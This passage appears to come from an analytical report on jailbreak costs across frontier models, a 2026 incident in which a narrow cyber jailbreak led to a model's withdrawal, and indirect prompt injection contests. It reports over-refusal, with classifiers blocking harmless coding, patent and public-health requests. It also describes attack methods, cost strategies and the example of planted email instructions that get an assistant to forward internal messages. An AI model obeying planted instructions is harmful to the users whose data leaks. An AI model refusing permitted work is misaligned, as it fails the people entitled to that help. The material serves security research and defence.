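Screening made a similar difference in the real estimates, cutting the cost of a jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok from $719 to $102, and for cyberattacks on Gemini from about $6,200 to $581. Varying the size of the screen or the other settings changed the dollar figures a lot, but Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini.

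These prices cover only the attempts. FAR.AI cautions that they assume the attacker already has the tools, including the collected techniques, a set of test requests and a grader that can recognise a good answer. They also assume that no account gets banned. At 9 cents an attempt, $102 buys about 1,100 attempts. If one in ten attempts cost the attacker a $20 account, the total would rise to roughly $2,400.

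The formula overstates the cost for some attackers, though. Someone who wants answers to ten questions can stop at the first jailbreak that answers them, without proving that it works on 75% of a domain.

### Average cost and cost by domain

The next table gives the formula's results for an attacker who screens first.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
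|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Grok's lowest figure by the formula is $102, but its average cost was $58, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average of $24 for cyberattacks. The averages are lower partly because they divide the total bill among all the jailbreaks found, without correcting for duplicates or allowing for the cost of confirming a jailbreak on 103 requests. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the average but the most expensive of its four broken domains by the formula, probably because many of its cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just passed.

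The average cost per jailbreak can also be lower for one domain than for the whole model. Suppose a team spends $100 in each of five domains and finds a total of four jailbreaks, each of which works in all five. Each domain has four jailbreaks for $100, or $25 apiece. Over the whole model, the team has spent $500 on four distinct jailbreaks, or $125 apiece.

Grok's $58 is therefore the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch article says $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. The technical results don't support that, because the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

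### What "more than $14,200" means

The formula would give an infinite cost where no candidate succeeded, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical bound instead. If none of N random trials succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/N. With no success in 1,000 candidates, for example, the rate is probably below 0.3%, so the first success would take at least 333 candidates on average. The team calculated the $14,200 figure from a bound of this kind.

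The bound is on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with a budget of $1,420 would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of success. The bound is also the same for every model that withstood the attacks, despite their different prices per attempt, so we can't use it to judge whether Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

More importantly, the bound applies only to random search through this pool of static attacks. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, because it leaves out attacks that adjust after each refusal. AISI's automated search, which does adjust, cost a few hundred dollars to run against the classifiers around earlier Claude and GPT models. So $14,200 is not necessarily the least that a determined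 attacker would have to pay.

### Why biology held in all four

Biology was the only domain in which Grok and Gemini had no universal jailbreak, most likely because their developers run separate filters for it. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each service blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. The table averages the two halves of the request set.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
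|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Biological weapons | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |

Gemini's service blocked almost every request in biology, the only domain where it held up, and almost none elsewhere. Grok's service followed a similar pattern but also blocked 39% of chemical requests. That did little good, since chemistry was still Grok's cheapest domain to break by the formula. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, which would be consistent with a new or better filter.

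Defences other than filters at this point also work. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in chemistry and explosives although its service blocked few requests there, so its training or its later checks must have stopped them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of that newer OpenAI model rarely refused requests about evading screening when its biology classifiers were switched off, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them even without the classifiers.

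The grader might also have missed some biological jailbreaks. It missed a third of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same grader recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. But the bar was probably harder to reach in biology than in the other domains.

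Researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, The Next Web reports, so FAR.AI's result does not mean that the models reveal nothing about the subject. Getting some information is easier than finding a reusable jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most requests. The Cisco researchers also steered the conversation as they went, which FAR.AI's static attacks did not allow.

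Strict filters can also block harmless requests. FAR.AI sent none, so a service that blocked everything would have come top. The Next Web also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones of the same type.

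### Moving to the weakest model

An attacker who will use any sufficiently capable model can choose the one that is cheapest to break. For chemical weapons, the cheapest of these four is Grok, at $102. If xAI made Grok as hard to break as Claude, the attacker's price would rise only to $307, because Gemini would become the cheapest. The price would pass $14,200 only if Google improved its safeguards as well. Stronger safeguards at one company therefore do little against this kind of attacker while a competitor's model is still cheap to break.

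FAR.AI responded with a "Minimal Standard" under which every leading model should withstand attacks like those in its test. Developers could meet it with publicly described defences that some of their competitors already use.

An attacker who doesn't know in advance which model is weakest can find out cheaply. Suppose they try the four models in random order and give up on each after spending $600, which is usually enough to break Grok or Gemini, the two weaker models. The average number of strong models they try before reaching a weak one is two-thirds, so not knowing the ranking costs them about $400. A published ranking saves them this money and spares them the risk of being caught by the companies that monitor most closely. FAR.AI evidently thinks the public pressure on companies with weaker models outweighs this help to attackers.

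The comparison covers four closed models and no open-weight ones, which makes the lowest price of breaking a model look higher than it is. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked in every domain, including biology.

Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to build their test. They collected its answers to all 360 requests to decide which details a harmful answer should contain, then graded the closed models partly by how many of those details their answers included. An attacker looking for this information could have got much of it from the free model.

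The closed models' safeguards still have some value. The team did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a stronger model might correct mistakes that would ruin a weapons project. But if an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, the safeguards withhold only the help a closed model could give beyond what the best open-weight one offers. If open-weight models catch up in biology, it will matter much less that all four closed models resisted the attacks.

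### Counting queries

FAR.AI measures what it costs to find one reusable jailbreak. Most other research measures how often a method succeeds on individual requests, which makes the ranking of methods depend on how many attempts each gets.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods on 200 harmful requests, allowing each method up to 100 queries per request. One, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. Another, TAP, uses a second language model to improve the prompt after each failure. On a small Llama model, TAP had the higher success rate after five queries (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96% to 91.5%).

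The table gives averages over five models, four of them open-weight and the fifth GPT-4o, which is now old.

| Method | Success within 100 queries | Average queries per request | Needs a second language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | yes |
| CodeAttack (eight fixed templates) | 90.7% | at most 8 | no |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 | no |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | yes |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | yes |

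Best-of-N looks much better here than in the 13-method survey described earlier, where it succeeded about 4% of the time. The survey also tested different models and judged success differently, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the gap.

He and colleagues count queries to the target because every black-box attack has to make them and the defender can see them. ReNeLLM needs few of these queries, but it makes many calls to the attacker's own model, which use computing time but don't risk detection. If one query in ten led to the loss of a $20 account, an attacker would lose about $85 worth of accounts per request with Best-of-N and about $8 with ReNeLLM. An attacker with many accounts but little computing power might still prefer Best-of-N.

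Attack methods have also kept improving. He and colleagues built a new attack from the cheap parts of earlier ones, and it succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries.

### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic operations an attack needs, including those of the attacker's own models and of the judge that checks the answers. It compares three methods on open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The results for Qwen2.5 7B, with up to ten steps per request, were as follows.

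| Method | Success within ten steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a suffix | 73% | 400 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 97% | 39 |
| Random choice among eight templates | 94% | 23 |

PAIR has the highest success rate by a narrow margin, but the templates reach 50% with about 40% less computation. The gradient search uses 17 times as much computation as the templates, succeeds less often, and needs the target's weights.

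With the gradient search, breaking Qwen2.5 7B takes 20 times as much computation as breaking the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but with templates it takes only 2.8 times as much. A larger model therefore gains the least protection against templates, the method that an attacker trying to save computation would choose. Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient search from 36% to 67%.

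All these attacks are cheap. The gradient search took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. At $1 an hour, that is at most about 5 cents per request, which will not deter anyone. Counting operations is still useful for comparing methods on small models. Outsiders can't count them for closed models, where queries and accounts probably matter more.

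### Models released since July

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, based on its own tests and on work with outside testers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives independent estimates for some later models of the chance that a single attempt gets past their safeguards.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
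|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, but the gap is now about twofold to fourfold. Biology safeguards are slightly weaker than chemistry safeguards for all three models, the reverse of what FAR.AI found. These figures don't show that the biology safeguards have become worse, because the two tests count different things. A filter can stop every jailbreak that works on 75% of a domain and still let through a few percent of single attempts.

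Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In one held in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference. Of the 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, although participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, 94% of people would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Some people probably tried only a few times, but skill must also differ greatly, as it did in Anthropic's bounties.

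Any of these prices and rates can also change without a new model release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' rates of refusing or answering biology questions stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%.

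## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5: how much a narrow jailbreak matters

FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that work on most requests in a domain. A narrow jailbreak works only on a limited kind of request, so it should be less useful to an attacker. But in June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow and minor. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much the jailbreak would help a real attacker.

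### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep that ability from the public. The main safeguards are classifiers, and when they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

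Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

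The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On June 26, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

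### What each side argued

In its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that it had never promised Fable 5 would resist every jailbreak. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and keep any others narrow, while monitoring for successful attacks. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring.

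Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. The earlier evidence supports this, since AISI has found a jailbreak, even a universal one, for every system it has tested.

The government has explained its position less fully. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. But he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. Another source accused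 Anthropic of dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. That evaluation is not public. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also mentions a report that officials suspected someone in China had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

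The government's concern would make sense even if Amazon's jailbreak did little harm by itself. When the model behind a filter is unusually dangerous, an easy way past one part of the filter is a reason to check the rest, and officials could not have known within a day how extensive the problem was. But the order addressed that concern poorly, because it left Americans free to use the jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service might have been able to use an American's account.

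### How much help the jailbreak gave

Amazon's report is not public (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*). The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. Kahn (2026), the AI editor at Fortune, summarises her findings. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to look for security problems, but they still got it to write repairs, which reveal where the flaws are. They then manually turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

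Anthropic later confirmed, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

An attacker who wanted only these results would therefore have gained nothing by breaking Fable 5. About 100 security professionals made a similar point in an open letter. Moussouris, who signed it, argued that defenders need this kind of help. As she described it, the jailbreak did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, which is to find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help.

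However, Anthropic's comparison can't show how much the technique might reveal in other code. A flaw that every model can find doesn't help distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Fable 5 might find harder flaws that the other models miss, and the same technique might get it to reveal them. Axios's sources said that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. To settle the question, someone would have to test the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos can find.

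### Claims of a universal jailbreak

More than 1,000 hours of testing before the release produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. If successes arrive at a constant rate, this implies with 95% confidence that finding one takes more than roughly 330 hours on average. FAR.AI's static attacks in July also produced no universal jailbreak.

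A jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed in June to have beaten Fable 5's safeguards. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Testers can mistake Opus 4.8's output for Fable 5's, because Opus 4.8 answers requests that are blocked on Fable 5.

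Pliny's July claim to have a universal technique remains unconfirmed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) cites universal jailbreaks for other leading models, including one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The only Fable 5 jailbreak it mentions is the alleged narrow one.

### What a 99% block rate means

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

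The classifier will probably classify a repeated request the same way each time, so its failures are likely to be concentrated in certain wordings or programs. An attacker has to find one of these, and can then reuse it.

The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report. Suppose an attacker invents new variants, and each independently has a chance q of getting through. The attacker needs 69 variants for an even chance of success if q is 1%, and 14 if q is 5%. Anthropic has not published q, and it would be hard to measure because it depends on how inventive the attacker is. AISI's automated search showed that an attacker can learn from blocked queries how to get past a classifier, so q may rise during the attack.

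The block rate hardly matters for the flaws in Amazon's report, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the attacker gets much the same help. The new classifier is useful mainly if the technique would also have revealed flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which nobody has publicly tested.

Moussouris wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Even a small increase can mean that it blocks more harmless requests than attacks. If ten in a million coding requests used the technique and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests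 for every attack it stopped. A lawyer at Steptoe found that Fable 5 had balked at bland patent questions about pharmaceutical products before the withdrawal and seemed "even touchier" afterwards.

Blocking more harmless requests also makes it harder to identify attackers by their accounts. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security. If the rate for ordinary programmers were 2%, a programmer with 500 sessions would trigger the safeguards about ten times. A rule that bans accounts after ten flags, which looked workable for Anthropic's biology and chemistry classifiers, would then ban many ordinary programmers. Anthropic could count only flags for clearly harmful requests, but someone searching for a jailbreak like Amazon's would trigger few of those.

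### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these its safety margin. It describes a jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin as minor, one that unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour as narrow and harmful, and one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours as universal. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores. The last column of the table applies them to Amazon's jailbreak as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it.

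| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that existing tools can't give, especially to experts | None shown |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several flaws, one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Little skill or effort needed to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Simple request, some manual work afterwards |
| Discoverability | Already public, or easy to find | Simple, and now widely reported |

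Reliability affects two of the scores. If only an expert can tell which of the model's answers are right, the capability gain is lower, and if the jailbreak takes many retries, it is harder to weaponize.

The grader adds up the four scores, but a jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Without this rule, a trick that gives no real help could get a high grade just by being easy and well known. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

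Amazon's jailbreak would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it gave no capability gain. The scale therefore doesn't settle the June dispute, which was about capability gain. The grader still has to choose the tools and code for the comparison, and a developer grading its own model has a reason to choose easy code. The rules let the grader raise a level, for instance when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that will take a long time to fix. If Moussouris is right that Amazon's technique can't be fixed, the grader might have a reason to raise its level, even though Moussouris considers it harmless.

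Breadth should probably count for less when narrow jailbreaks are cheap. Suppose an attack requires five kinds of help, and a different narrow jailbreak provides each one. If each jailbreak costs $1,000 to find, the attacker pays $5,000, which may be much less than a universal jailbreak would cost. The draft scale allows for this by letting the grader raise the level when several jailbreaks work together. None of the four scores includes the risk of being banned, which would increase with each extra search.

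### Reporting jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outsiders often have no good way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic accept jailbreak reports about biological and chemical weapons, but only from approved participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

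After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Anthropic opened a less restrictive programme for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. The programme doesn't pay, so someone who could sell a jailbreak still has a financial reason to sell it.

Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company has fixed what they reported. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) gives one researcher's unconfirmed account of reporting two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved, but the researcher says that one still worked months later with the same prompts, and that Anthropic did not reply to further reports.

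Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rules for grading jailbreaks and to let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

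If such a body had existed in June, officials could have received an independent grade along with Amazon's report. The grade might not have changed their decision, since they were also worried about Mythos itself. A waiting period helps only if the company can use it to fix the problem. If the technique is inseparable from ordinary programming work, as Moussouris believes, the company can't block it without also refusing some of that work.

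## Instructions planted for AI agents: attacking a model the attacker cannot see

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker often sees none of the model's responses, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot sees each answer and can adjust the next request. Suppose an employee uses an AI assistant that reads email and can send messages. An attacker emails the employee an instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads that email along with the others. If it treats the instruction as the employee's own, it forwards the messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which gives this example, points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

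The assistant can make this mistake because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information.

### What the attacker doesn't know

The attacker usually doesn't know which model the assistant runs on, what instructions its developer gave it, or what its tools are called. They also don't know what the employee will ask, or whether the assistant will open the email.

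The attacker also gets little feedback. If the stolen messages arrive, the attacker knows the attack worked. If nothing arrives, the email may have gone unread, a filter may have removed it, or the model may have ignored the instruction. The attacker can't tell which of these happened, and each would require a different change.

However, many agents are products that anyone can buy, so an attacker can set up their own inbox, send it test emails and watch what the assistant does. This restores much of the feedback, although the developer may notice the tests, and the victim's assistant will have different emails and perhaps different tools. The attacker can also reach many agents with the same planted text, since a web page takes no more work to write if ten thousand agents read it than if one does.

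### A contest with a hidden assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest that withheld much of this information. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a particular message to a particular address. They couldn't see what the assistant wrote, and they didn't know its system instructions or the exact names of its tools. But the organisers told them how the defences worked, how the assistant selected emails, and which steps each attempt had completed. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

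In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams sent about 371,000 emails, of which about 362,000 reached the assistant. The table shows what happened to those emails, grouped by whether the defences detected them.

| | Undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant tried to send a message | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| To the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
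| With the right content as well | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails in the first column count as successes, about one in 120. The detectors caught 88% of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded. The assistant tried to send a message after 19% of detected emails but only 4% of undetected ones. Apparently, wording that hides an instruction from a detector often makes the model less likely to follow it.

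The contest provides little evidence about how likely an assistant is to read a planted email. In two of the four levels, the assistant always read it. In the other two, the assistant searched for emails on a topic that the participants knew in advance, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the topic.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that successful teams sent an average of 89 emails before their first success on a given task against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model that judged whether each email was an attack. If each test email cost 5 cents, 506 of them would cost about $25. If one in ten also led to the loss of a $20 account, the total would be about $1,040. The number of emails varied widely between teams, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded. On the task of stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier,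 32% beat the judge, and 17% beat all the defences together. These rates are for GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models in the contest.

Microsoft then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase with about 91,000 more emails. Nobody got past the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft had changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most.

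Both models are now old, but after the contest the team replayed attacks on newer ones, this time counting any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5. On earlier tests for agents, GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time. Those tests used a few fixed templates, while many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

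The team also approximated an attacker who gets no feedback. They had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked in the contest, without letting it see results or revise its failures. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. At that rate, an attacker who sent such emails blindly to an assistant running GPT-5.2, with no other filter, would need about 50 for one success. Writing 50 emails with a language model costs almost nothing, so lack of feedback does not by itself make the attack expensive.

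### Contests with visible agents

Gray Swan's contests let participants watch the agent respond. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. They could attack through the conversation or through material the agent read.

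The paper reports a much higher success rate for planted instructions (27.1%) than for direct requests (5.7%). When the goal was to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These figures are useful mainly for comparing the two kinds of attack, because the paper's combined rate of 12.7% doesn't match its totals, which imply that 3.4% of all attempts succeeded.

Another contest, in late 2025, tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. This rule makes the test harder for attackers but more realistic, because a user who notices something wrong may be able to limit the damage.

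| Contest | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 371,000 | 3,000 | about 120 |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 (direct and indirect) | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 29 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 31 |

Attackers in Microsoft's contest needed about four times as many attempts as those in Gray Swan's. They had less information and had to get past separate detectors, but the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each obstacle contributed.

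The late-2025 average also combines very different models. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13. Their success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the contest against every model, even the strongest, so they didn't run out of ideas.

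Dziemian and colleagues consider their test conditions easier for attackers than real ones. Participants saw the conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They could also test an attack repeatedly before submitting it. A real attacker could get some of this information by practising on a bought copy of the product, but would not learn what was in the victim's conversation that way.

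However, each attack had only one turn to work. An attacker who can reply to an agent's messages, or plant text in several places the agent will visit, has options that the contest didn't test.

### Which model to practise on

An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses can develop an attack on one model and hope it transfers to the victim's. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

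The late-2025 contest shows that the choice of practice model matters a lot. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, often worked on weaker models, but they worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Jailbreaks seem to follow the same pattern.

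An attacker who cannot see the target model may therefore do best to practise on the strongest model they can buy access to. At the contest's success rates, finding one attack takes about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5, compared with 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 5 cents an attempt, that costs $10 on Opus 4.5 and 60 cents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt also carries a 10% chance of losing a $20 account, the costs rise to $410 and about $25. For the extra money, the attacker gets an attack that works on many more of the agents that might read it. Practising on a free open-weight model avoids bans but seems to produce attacks that work mainly on weaker models.

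These transfer rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. The replays changed the model but kept the task, the tools and the conversation the same. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it to others, which may have inflated the rates. Many attacks didn't work reliably even on the model where they had first succeeded.

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attack emails on a new model and in a new setting, without adapting them to either. Participants had written the emails for GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight model Phi-3. On GPT-4o, 58% of the replayed attacks worked in the original email assistant, and 37% worked in a coding agent that also had an email tool.

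Some attacks work on many targets with little adjustment. In the late-2025 contest, one template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models after changes to a sentence or a few words. One participant submitted all 63 versions. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* similarly reports that many of the 1,433 winning attacks in AgentBeats, a contest the company ran with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same kind of persuasion on agents with quite different jobs. An attacker who finds such a template can reuse that work against many kinds of victims, and needs to know less about each of them.

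### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the injection contest with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New rounds are useful because developers can train their models on old attacks, so a good score on last year's collection may not show how well a model resists new ones. Gray Swan counts 19 contests of all kinds since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and over $1 million in prizes.

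The largest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Participants attack agents together with the software companies use to run them, not just the models. This should give a better idea of what a purchased product can withstand.

Matt Fredrikson, who heads Gray Swan, said that clever participants in the company's first contest, in 2024, could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Attacking agents now takes considerably more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. But Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, the shortage of attackers may last only until more people have a reason to learn.

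### One attempt or fifteen

Developers test new models with attacks from Gray Swan's contests and report the results in the models' system cards. The results depend on k, the number of attempts allowed. The success rate at k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works, averaged over the scenarios.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported these rates for 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected because they transferred well between models.

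| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
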